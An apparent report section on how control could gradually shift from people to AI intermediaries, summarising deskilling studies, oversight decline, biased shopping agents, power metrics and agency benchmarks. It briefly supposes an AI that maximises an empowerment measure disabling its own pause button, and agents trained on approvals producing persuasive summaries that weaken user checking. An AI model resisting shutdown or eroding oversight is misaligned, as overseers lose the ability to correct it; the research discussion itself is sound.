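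Anthropic and OpenAI delegate mostly to their own models, so they don't have to worry that their supplier will raise the price or steer them towards a business partner. They still risk a model pursuing something other than what they wanted. But their records are a poor guide to what happens when a hospital or a piano tuner hands the same share of work to an AI that somebody else controls.

### What the logs leave out

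Usage logs don't record what people would have done without AI. Someone who asks Claude to write a break-up message might otherwise have written a kinder one alone, borrowed a friend's words, or stayed in the relationship. The log is the same in each case, even though Claude's help led to a less kind message in the first, replaced a friend's help in the second, and may have changed the person's life in the third.

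Logs also don't show whether people could still manage without AI. Suppose a retired editor who finds job applications tedious and someone who has never written one both have Claude write all their applications for a year. Their logs could be nearly identical, but if Claude disappeared, the editor would just spend more time on applications, while the other person might miss out on a job. Experiments can test this by taking the AI away and measuring what people can do.

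Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked for one script in March was asking for ten a day by December. Oberman's model predicts this kind of growing reliance. A company's logs would be more useful as an early warning if it followed the same users over time, though they would still cover only part of those users' lives. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI, and that it had previously been unable to see Claude's effects outside users' sessions.

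Outside researchers have even less access to the evidence. The three groups that Anthropic gave access could each ask Claude questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, but they saw only categories and percentages. The results depended heavily on how the groups worded their questions, and a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories without anyone noticing. The groups could first test their questions on a public collection of chats, but those chats show more casual use of AI, and some questions that worked well on them failed on Claude's logs.

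Logs also end when someone stops using a company's AI. Anthropic can't tell from them whether a former user has moved to ChatGPT, gone back to doing the work alone or stopped doing it.

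## Experiments on delegation: skills, checking and biased buying agents

Researchers have tested how well doctors, programmers and people solving puzzles perform without AI after using it. They know less about whether people keep checking an AI agent's work. Much of the evidence on AI shopping agents comes from simulated markets.

### Doctors on the days without AI

A doctor performing a colonoscopy looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

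Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it or not depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

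The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the decline.

The centres' workload rose after Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study increased from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, thought this increase might explain the fall in detection (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come in. Chance may have played a part too, since the rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it was initially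 highest, at 39.7 percent, and unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The results on days with AI seem to weaken the case for lost skill. On those days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, below the 28.4 percent they found before they had any AI. In earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by about 8 points. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, AI should have brought them back to at least their old rate. Something, such as different patients or more hurried doctors, may therefore have lowered detection on all days. The doctors may also have become less careful whether the software was on or off.

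Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rates before and after AI were about the same.

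Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before the final measurements, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might fade after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The Norwegian study could have missed a loss, however. About 17 months passed between the first and last phases for the less experienced doctors, and ordinary practice in that time might have offset any loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

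Some studies report gains. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, conclude that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. They studied only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but three years of practice could hide a loss of skill there too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

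### Skills that people never learn

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI chat assistant. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a code library that was new to them. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, could write full solutions to both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

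The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin call this 17 percent, although 4.15 is about 15 percent of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. AI didn't make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

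Recordings of their screens show that people in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
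| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The two people in the last row handed over about as much coding as those in the first, yet they learned the most. People may therefore lose little skill by delegating a task if they spend a few more minutes understanding the result. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so these two may have been keener to learn.

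The quiz immediately followed the tasks, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last a month. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, because people who use an agent don't even have to work out what to ask. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells such agents, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, so the company's commercial interests don't explain this result.

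In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. This was a problem for the studies, but it also suggests that AI is hard to refuse. The participants were online workers doing a task for money, so they had an obvious reason to finish quickly.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports similar results from larger randomised trials, in which 1,222 people did tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, then did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. This loss of persistence could make it harder to relearn an old skill after leaving an AI service.

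*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles in three stages, with simulated AI help available only in the second. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the third stage. The second finding is weaker because people who struggle with puzzles are more likely to ask for help, though the first stage does show how good each person was beforehand.

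AI use doesn't seem to slow everyone's learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users with stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of those who had also qualified for elite contests. The paper argues that contests without AI select for people who use it alongside practice rather than in place of it. These are correlations, and people may turn to AI because they have stopped improving.

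Failing to learn a skill is different from losing one. The piano tuner could run her own bookings before she had an assistant, so the study of Polish doctors is the closest match for her, though it didn't assign anyone at random. The programming trial is a better guide to what might happen to her apprentice, who has had the assistant since his first day and might never learn to work alone.

### Whether people keep checking

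People who still have a skill must also use it to catch an AI's mistakes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. They draw on more than forty years of research but give few sample sizes or effect sizes. Much of this research predates AI agents, and some of the evidence on current agents comes from blog posts and an anonymous Reddit comment.

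Experiments on medical images offer some of the clearest evidence that people look less carefully when they have help. Budzyń and colleagues describe one on breast X-rays in which doctors became significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. In another, doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. Attention can therefore drop as soon as help is available, before skills have had time to fade.

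People also rely on poor clues about whether an answer is right. According to Mitchell and colleagues, studies by Kabir and by Ding found that users took a fluent style or citations as signs of accuracy. People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own.

How much people check an AI's suggestions depends partly on the product's design. The paper cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which designs that made people think before accepting a suggestion reduced overreliance. Users may like such designs less, so a company that wants good ratings has a reason to leave them out.

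The paper's best evidence on AI agents is a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of experienced software developers. The developers tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and work well when the tests are good, but the study doesn't measure how many errors developers miss by relying on them.

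Research on automation since Bainbridge has described similar problems. Endsley and Kiris (1995) described an "out-of-the-loop" problem in people who only monitor a system, and Cummings and colleagues (2013) studied boredom and distraction in people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude from this work that people engage less effectively with a system that rarely needs them.

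Checking also becomes less rewarding as an agent improves. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 200 tasks and its user carefully checks one task in ten. She will catch a mistake about once every 2,000 tasks, which is once every 100 days if the agent does 20 tasks a day. She could easily conclude that checking is a waste of time.

The paper also mentions brain recordings by Kosmyna and colleagues, which showed weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with AI. I give this little weight. It is unsurprising that people's brains worked differently while they had help, and this doesn't establish that they had lost an ability.

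Mitchell and colleagues respond to the possible objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate a page, while an agent asks her to approve actions in the middle of a running plan. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to get used to them. This is a reasonable argument that adapting could be hard, but not evidence that people fail to adapt.

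The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, tired users who approve everything could teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users even less careful. The idea resembles Oberman's model, except that here users' tiredness starts the process. The paper reports no experiment that demonstrates the loop. It also reports no trial in which people oversee an agent for months and then have to catch planted errors, which would be the most direct test of its main claim.

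### Markets where agents do the buying

Someone who rarely checks what her agent buys depends on how well it chooses, and shopping agents have biases that others could exploit. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites the ACES benchmark, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the page 77 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar biases. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for AI agents, shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Affonso reports that replying quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. The models in ACES date from 2025, and newer agents such as Muse may choose differently.

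Affonso simulated what could happen if a shopping platform and its sellers learned to profit from such habits. The market has one platform, six sellers of differing quality and one AI agent that buys for consumers. The platform chooses how much sellers' payments count in its ranking, which products get a badge such as "Best Seller", and whether to add a decoy that makes another product look better. Sellers choose how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the agent and how much to bid for a good position. The agent gives each product a score:

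score = α × quality − β × price + bias

α (alpha) and β (beta) set how much weight the agent gives to quality and price. The bias term adds points for a good position, a badge, a tailored description or a decoy. The agent's choice then follows the same kind of formula that Hron and colleagues use for viewers' attention, so a higher score makes a purchase more likely but never certain.

Suppose two kettles have the same bias points, and the better one scores 0.25 higher on quality and price. The agent buys the better one 56 percent of the time. If the worse kettle moves into a position worth 2 extra points, the agent buys the worse one 85 percent of the time. In the simulation, position matters 8 to 10 times as much as differences in quality and price, a ratio Affonso based on the ACES results, so this example isn't extreme.

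The platform and the sellers learn through Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each estimates how profitable every option is, tries the options, and adjusts its estimates towards the profits that follow. They never communicate, and they don't need to know that the agent has biases. Affonso ran the market for 20,000 rounds, repeated this 100 times, and measured consumer surplus, defined as the quality of the purchased product minus its price.

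| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the platform ranks by quality and descriptions are honest | 0.303 | |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learn, consumers lose more than twice the 17.4 percent they would lose if the two effects simply added up. When the ranking depends on quality, sellers of better products earn higher margins and can spend more on their descriptions, so tailored descriptions lead the agent towards good products. When payments influence the ranking enough, sellers of worse products can buy the top positions, where tailored descriptions work best. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because companies at different levels of the market profit from the same weakness without agreeing to anything. Competition authorities usually look for evidence of coordination,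 which would not exist here.

In another test with fixed ranking rules, the sellers' tactics helped consumers when payments made up 67 percent of the ranking or less, and hurt them badly at 100 percent. Affonso describes this as a switch with no middle ground. But the test included no values between 67 and 100 percent, so the harm might grow gradually over that range.

The main result holds across 82 variations of the simulation, including eight learning methods, and disappears only when Affonso removes the agent's biases. This suggests that the choice of learning method matters little, but it also shows how much the result depends on the assumed biases. Affonso acknowledges using a formula in place of real language models, because running thousands of purchases through them would take too much computing power. The simulated agent never improves, and consumers can't switch to another agent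 or shop.

Position bias alone produces a loss of 29.4 percent, most of the total. An agent's maker could perhaps remove much of it by shuffling the products before passing them to the model. Shuffling wouldn't help if the platform had already left the best products out of the search results. A company that runs both the shop and the agent also might not want to fix the bias.

Affonso compares the outcome with an ideal shop that ranks only by quality. People who shop for themselves also favour whatever is at the top of the page, so the simulation doesn't show that they would be worse off with an agent. Affonso argues that shared AI systems are easier to exploit because a trick that works on one shopper fails on another, whereas the same trick works on millions of copies of an agent. That is plausible, but testing it would require real agents and real shoppers in the same market.

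If sellers had no other way to reach customers, even an unbiased agent could reduce what they earn. Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary*. Suppose a seller has one item that costs her nothing, and the only buyer values it between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. If she sells directly, her best price is $50. The buyer accepts half the time, so she earns $25 on average.

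Now suppose an intermediary controls access to the buyer and can add its own fee after seeing the seller's price. The seller's best price is still $50, and by the paper's formula the intermediary's best fee is $25. The total price is now $75, which the buyer accepts only a quarter of the time. The seller's average income halves to $12.50, the intermediary earns an average of $6.25, and the buyer either pays more or goes without. In less ordinary cases, the intermediary can take nearly everything. But the model assumes a monopoly from the start, so it shows what an intermediary could do with complete control over access, not how it would gain that control.

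### Which links have experimental support

The argument about control depends on people moving from using AI to relying on it to being unable to leave it. Experiments have tested some of these steps much better than others.

| Link | Best evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper help leads to more use | *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | Some, from logic puzzles |
| People who use AI learn less | Shen and Tamkin; Liu | Good over short periods |
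| Experts lose skills they already have | Budzyń and colleagues; Pedersen and colleagues | Mixed, with no randomised trial |
| People check less when they have help | Experiments on medical images | Some, but little with AI agents |
| Reliance keeps growing over months | None of these studies | None |
| Platforms and sellers exploit buyers' agents | Affonso | Simulation only |
| People's outside options get worse | None of these studies | None |

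A lower quiz score does not by itself show that someone has a worse outside option. The tuner's outside option also depends on her client records, her savings and whether another assistant could take over. None of these experiments measured what people would lose by leaving, or compared their earnings after they lost an AI with what they would have earned if they had never used it.

Experiments that measure learning are also limited in size. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), they have had about a thousand participants at most, while the datasets with millions of observations contain no measure of learning. A few educational platforms have both large datasets and measures of learning, but people mostly use those platforms to study, not to hand over their work.

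The Norwegian study had the most useful design for this question because its measurements continued after the AI was removed. A similar study of bookkeepers or booking clerks could track their income as well as their accuracy, and how many went back to the AI before they had recovered.

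## How a transfer of control could be measured early

A company that adopts an AI system usually tracks whether people like it, how often it is right and how many people use it. All three measures can improve while control moves to the intermediary.

The piano tuner's satisfaction reflects what her assistant does for her now and doesn't show what she could do without it. Sharma and colleagues found that users can even give higher ratings to conversations that risk distorting their judgement. Accuracy measures the assistant's work. If double bookings fall from four a month to one, she gets a better service, but the number doesn't show whether she would notice the remaining one. Adoption rises when a service is good, but also when it has become hard to do without, as it did for the forty restaurants.

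Accuracy also doesn't measure how an agent behaves when it lacks information. Scale Labs gives agents programming and database tasks with missing information and lets them decide whether to ask a person. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed roughly 20 percent of the tasks, but Gemini scored 43 percent for asking the right questions, against about 30 percent for GLM. An agent that guesses instead of asking makes decisions that a better agent would leave to its user.

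### Better AI or less checking

Suppose the tuner corrects 12 of every 100 drafts in January and only 3 in June. The assistant may now make mistakes in just 3 drafts, all of which she catches, or it may still make mistakes in 12 and she has stopped reading most of the drafts. Her record of corrections would be the same in both cases.

Someone can distinguish these cases by mixing 20 drafts with known mistakes, such as a wrong date, in with the real ones and making sure that none of the planted drafts is sent. If the tuner catches 18, or 90 percent, her 3 corrections imply about 3.3 real mistakes per 100 drafts. If she catches 5, or 25 percent, they imply 12.

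The tester should also count the good drafts that the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects a fifth of all drafts at random will catch about a fifth of the planted errors without reading them. The share of drafts with planted errors that the reviewer rejects, minus the share of good drafts rejected, gives a rough measure of informed overruling.

If planted errors are easier to spot than real mistakes, the tuner will look more careful than she is. She may also check harder if she knows about the test. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate, since someone who catches 10 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent.

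A period without AI measures what people can still do themselves. The tuner could switch off the assistant for a week every three months and count the tunings she manages to book. The first days may go badly even if she is only out of practice, so she should compare the end of the week with the beginning. She also needs a count from before she had the assistant. If she knows the week is coming, she may put off her awkward clients until it is over.

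Both tests are worth doing because she might pass only one. If she catches errors but can't run her bookings alone, she can veto a bad decision but can't easily stop using the AI. If she can run them alone but misses the errors, she may never notice that she should stop using it.

### What the mathematical measures count

AI safety researchers have tried to define power precisely enough to compute it. Turner and colleagues' measure, called POWER, averages how well a perfect planner could do across many possible goals. The result depends on which goals one includes and how one weights them. Oberman rejects POWER partly for this reason, and also because a person can score highly when good outcomes are within reach, even if their own choices make little difference.

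Empowerment, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005, leaves goals out:

empowerment = the most information that a person's actions can carry about later states

Four buttons give log₂ 4, or 2 bits, if each reliably produces a different result, and 0 bits if they all do the same thing. The measure captures whether actions make a difference but not how much the difference matters, so a choice between four careers counts the same as a choice between four wallpapers.

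Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring goals back by counting how many a person can reach:

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)²

Squaring the chances of success gives more weight to reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose among four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, has 0 bits. The chances also account for human mistakes, so a very long menu can reduce a person's power. An AI system that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many options as possible.

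Suppose the tuner has four possible goals for next month, such as earning more or keeping Fridays free. If she misses the goal she chose, she is equally likely to end up with any of the other three. The table uses a simplified version of POWER in which each goal has the same weight and reaching it is worth 1.

| Situation | Chance of reaching her goal | POWER | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's power |
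|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 90% | 0.90 | 1.37 bits | 1.70 bits |
| With the assistant | 95% | 0.95 | 1.63 bits | 1.85 bits |
| After losing it a year later | 50% | 0.50 | 0.21 bits | 0 bits |

All three measures rise while she has the assistant and fall sharply when she loses it. The assumption about whether the assistant keeps working therefore matters more here than the choice of measure. Heitzig and Potham's calculation includes the AI's expected help, so an assistant could raise her score while making itself indispensable. They acknowledge that an AI system maximising their measure might even disable its own pause button if it considered itself very empowering. As one remedy, they suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or against people. Measuring the tuner's outside option instead requires assuming that the assistant is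 gone.

The measures agree whenever one person can do everything another can and more. Otherwise they may disagree, as in Oberman's example of a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere.

Adding up several people's power raises a further problem, because one person's gain can hide another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use a formula that gives more weight to people with little power:

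total = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × power)

With ξ (xi) set to 1, as in the earlier paper, two people with 1 bit each have a total of 0. If one rises to 10 bits and the other falls to 0, the total drops slightly below 0, whereas a simple sum would rise from 2 to 10. A platform owner's gain therefore can't make up for a customer losing her last real choice.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment simulated a small grid with one person. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside without knowing where the person wanted to go. Real life is much harder to model because nobody can list all the piano tuner's possible goals or her chance of reaching each one.

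### Testing how assistants behave

Some researchers test whether an assistant's replies leave people in charge, which is easier than measuring the people. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, scored 25 AI models on six behaviours:

- asking clarifying questions
- respecting the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
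- declining to act as a friend, partner or human professional

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated how well each would work as a test. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups and took one from each. Another model, o3, scored the replies, starting at 10 points and deducting for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding a result without a direct explanation. A reply that asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment got 10 points, and one that simply explained the result got 0.

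Average scores ranged from 24 percent for asking clarifying questions to 42 percent for respecting users' values. Leaving important decisions to the user is the behaviour closest to this report's concern with delegation. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent on it, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. A typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended what to do.

Newer models weren't consistently better. They asked far more clarifying questions, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7 percent on refusing close relationships, while Claude 3.5 models scored around 90. A low score isn't always bad. Anthropic's models did worst on respecting users' values, but those tests used deliberately strange values, such as caring about palindromes more than money, and some users might welcome an assistant that questioned them.

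The researchers also had 468 people mark 900 of the replies. The agreement between o3 and the average human mark was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the agreement between individual people and the average of the others was only 0.32. o3 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a group of people, but people disagree a lot about which replies support someone's agency.

HumanAgencyBench's published scores stop at 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and each test is a single message. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a benchmark with newer models and longer conversations. It tests ten models on 809 behaviours in six scenarios each, for a total of 48,540 simulated conversations. In the category for agency and purpose, models showed the desirable behaviour in 56.0 percent of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour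 in 43.9 percent. Learning was the weakest category, at 45.9 and 16.3 percent respectively.

Longer conversations reveal failures that a single message would miss. One model gave a balanced account of a job offer, but told the user to turn it down when the user pressed for an answer. The simulated users apply such pressure on purpose, so the percentages don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The accompanying paper, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), leaves the link between test results and users' eventual outcomes for future research and argues against judging a model by a single score.

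Developers publish little of their own data on transfers of control. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on AI, began tracking human agency and people's ability to contest decisions. But AI News reports that most leading models have no published results on the report's human-agency benchmarks.

Even perfect scores wouldn't show that users keep control. The tuner could answer every clarifying question with "whatever you think".

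### Indicators for people, organisations and markets

The table lists nine practical indicators. They are proposals based on the cases and experiments so far, and none has an established pass mark.

| Level | Indicator | Where the data would come from | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Unaided performance | Regular periods without AI, compared with results from before its adoption | A slow first day, or harder work than before |
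| Person | Informed overruling | Planted errors mixed with good work | Errors that are harder to spot than real ones |
| Organisation | Time to resume a task by hand | Timed drills | Key staff are on holiday, or the workload has grown |
| Organisation | Cost of changing provider | Rivals' quotes and a trial move | A one-off cost that the new provider would refund |
| Organisation | Decisions nobody can explain | Interviews with staff about a random sample of decisions | Staff couldn't explain such decisions before AI either |
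| Market | Concentration | Agents' shares of purchases, from payment companies and shops | Everyone likes one agent and could easily leave it |
| Market | Portability | Test accounts moved from one agent to another | The missing data is old or useless |
| Market | Blocked agents | Regular test visits to large websites | A site is stopping fraud, or the agent is faulty |
| Market | Routes of appeal | Numbers of complaints, replies and reversals | Few reversals because most decisions were right |

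Some of these measures can miss a real problem. Staff may invent a plausible reason for an order the agent chose, so an interviewer should compare their answers with the agent's record. A company can claim that customers may export their data even if no rival can read the file. A better test of portability is to give a replacement agent last month's tasks and see how many it can complete.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. A market split equally among four agents scores 0.25, while a market where one agent has 70 percent and three have 10 percent each scores 0.52. Both markets have four agents, but users in the second depend much more on one company.

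The levels need to be measured separately because people can keep their skills and still lose their outside option. If concert halls began taking bookings only from agents, the tuner might pass every test of unaided work but still be unable to find clients.

### An invented purchasing department

Suppose an office-furniture maker places 1,000 orders a quarter and hands purchasing to an AI agent over a year. The figures are invented. The agent drafts every order from the start, and the firm's two buyers have 24 hours to stop each one. In the second quarter the agent begins choosing suppliers, and in the third it begins negotiating prices. In the fourth, one buyer moves to sales.

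Before the firm began using the agent, 25 orders in 1,000 contained a mistake. The firm has ten working days of stock and could spend $25,000 on an emergency change of provider. For simplicity, we assume the buyers never stop a good order.

| Indicator | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Limit | First warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff satisfaction, out of 10 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 8.7 | Below 7 | Never |
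| Mistakes that got through, per 1,000 orders | 20 | 18 | 15 | 12 | Above 25 | Never |
| Orders the buyers stopped, per 1,000 | 80 | 42 | 15 | 4 | No clear limit | None |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 5 | Below two thirds | Q3 |
| Working days to resume by hand | 2 | 5 | 12 | 30 | Above 10 | Q3 |
| Cost of changing provider | $5,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 | Above $25,000 | Q4 |
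| Orders nobody could explain, out of 40 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 | Above 8 | Q3 |

A manager who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the project was going very well. The third row is ambiguous without the planted errors. The buyers caught 80 percent of those in the first quarter, so the 80 orders they stopped imply that the agent made about 100 mistakes. They caught 25 percent in the fourth quarter, so the 4 orders they stopped imply about 16.

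The buyers stopped one twentieth as many orders because the agent improved by a factor of about six and they became about a third as likely to catch a mistake. If they had still caught 80 percent of mistakes, about 3 would have got through in the fourth quarter instead of 12, so the fall in errors hid a loss of quality as well as a loss of control.

A cautious statistician wouldn't trust the third-quarter warning from the planted errors, because catching 10 of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate above two thirds. The fourth-quarter result is much clearer. Planting 80 errors a quarter would have given a clear result sooner, but it would have kept the buyers more alert and changed what the firm was trying to measure.

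The time needed to resume by hand gives the most useful warning. It doesn't exceed the firm's ten days of stock until the third quarter, but by the second it has already risen from 2 days to 5, and another rise by the same factor would take it to 12.5. The firm could therefore act in the second quarter, while both buyers still work there. Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, so repeating the drill would be a sensible first response.

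To get these figures without stopping buying for 30 days, the firm could have its remaining staff place 50 orders by hand and estimate from their speed and mistakes how long a full return would take.

### Where to set the limit

The firm's ten-day limit has a clear basis, because production stops when the stock runs out, but its limit for unexplained orders is only a guess. A hospital pharmacy might need to resume within an hour, while the tuner could get through a week of disruption.

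Nobody knows what the equivalent of ten days' stock would be for a whole society. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, but they say there is no agreed measure of either, and they offer no universal safety threshold. The gap might be growing but still leave a comfortable margin, or be steady but already unsafe. Sahoo assumed, rather than measured, the point of no return in the simulation.

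Researchers could look for better limits by following several hundred firms for years, recording which ones managed to take tasks back, and checking which early measurements had predicted the failures. That wouldn't work for civilisation as a whole, because there is only one to study and its failure to recover is the outcome to avoid.

Even a fairly good test would produce many false alarms if harmful transfers were rare. Suppose 50 firms in 1,000 are losing control. A test that detects 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would flag 40 firms correctly and 95 by mistake. Only about 30 percent of its warnings would be right, so a warning should lead to a closer look before anyone bans an agent.

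Limits also become less informative once people have a reason to meet them. A firm that knows the date of its drill can rehearse, and a developer can train a model to pass an agency test. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using their scores as a target. Outside inspectors would need to check the measurements. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how arms inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical, only one of which was banned by treaty. They say there is no comparable way to detect harm from AI in advance. An unannounced drill may be the nearest substitute for measuring dependence on an agent.

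### Plans for an index

In an interview recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud told Wiblin that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was trying with others to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The project did not yet have settled measures. Duvenaud said the difficulty was defining what a group of people wants and what would have happened if the group's influence had been greater or smaller.

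The public website *Tracking AI Influence* already collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. It can help people follow adoption, but more AI influence doesn't always mean less human control. For example, a town whose doctors all use AI but can work without it would score high on influence, even though losing the software would do little harm.

Duvenaud is also working on a way to test forecasts of social change. He and his colleagues want to train a language model only on text from before 1930 and see how well it predicts headlines from 1940. If a forecasting method worked for the past, they could use it with a current model to forecast 2035. The same approach might show whether a proposed indicator would have given warning of earlier losses of influence, although old newspapers recorded some people's losses much better than others'.

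In his list of research projects, Raymond Douglas treated measurement as a set of open questions. He wanted as many ideas for indicators as possible and thought even small parts of the work would be useful. He called this the project he most wished he could do himself, but said he was making no effort to do it.

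## Ways to slow or reverse a transfer of control

The hypothetical furniture maker learned in the third quarter that it would need 12 working days to resume buying by hand. If its buyers placed some orders themselves again, they would keep their skills, but changing provider would cost as much as before. A contract that let the firm export its records would reduce that cost but wouldn't stop the agent from favouring suppliers that pay the agent's maker. Neither measure would help a small supplier that the agent no longer considers. These problems need separate remedies, most of which are still proposals.

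### Keeping people able to judge and do the work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists more than twenty measures for keeping human oversight effective. Some are product features. The software could ask a buyer to record her own choice of supplier before it shows the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't sway her. Before a large order, it could ask what evidence would change her mind. It could also check small related orders for wrong totals and dates and present them in one batch, which would save her attention for decisions that need judgement.

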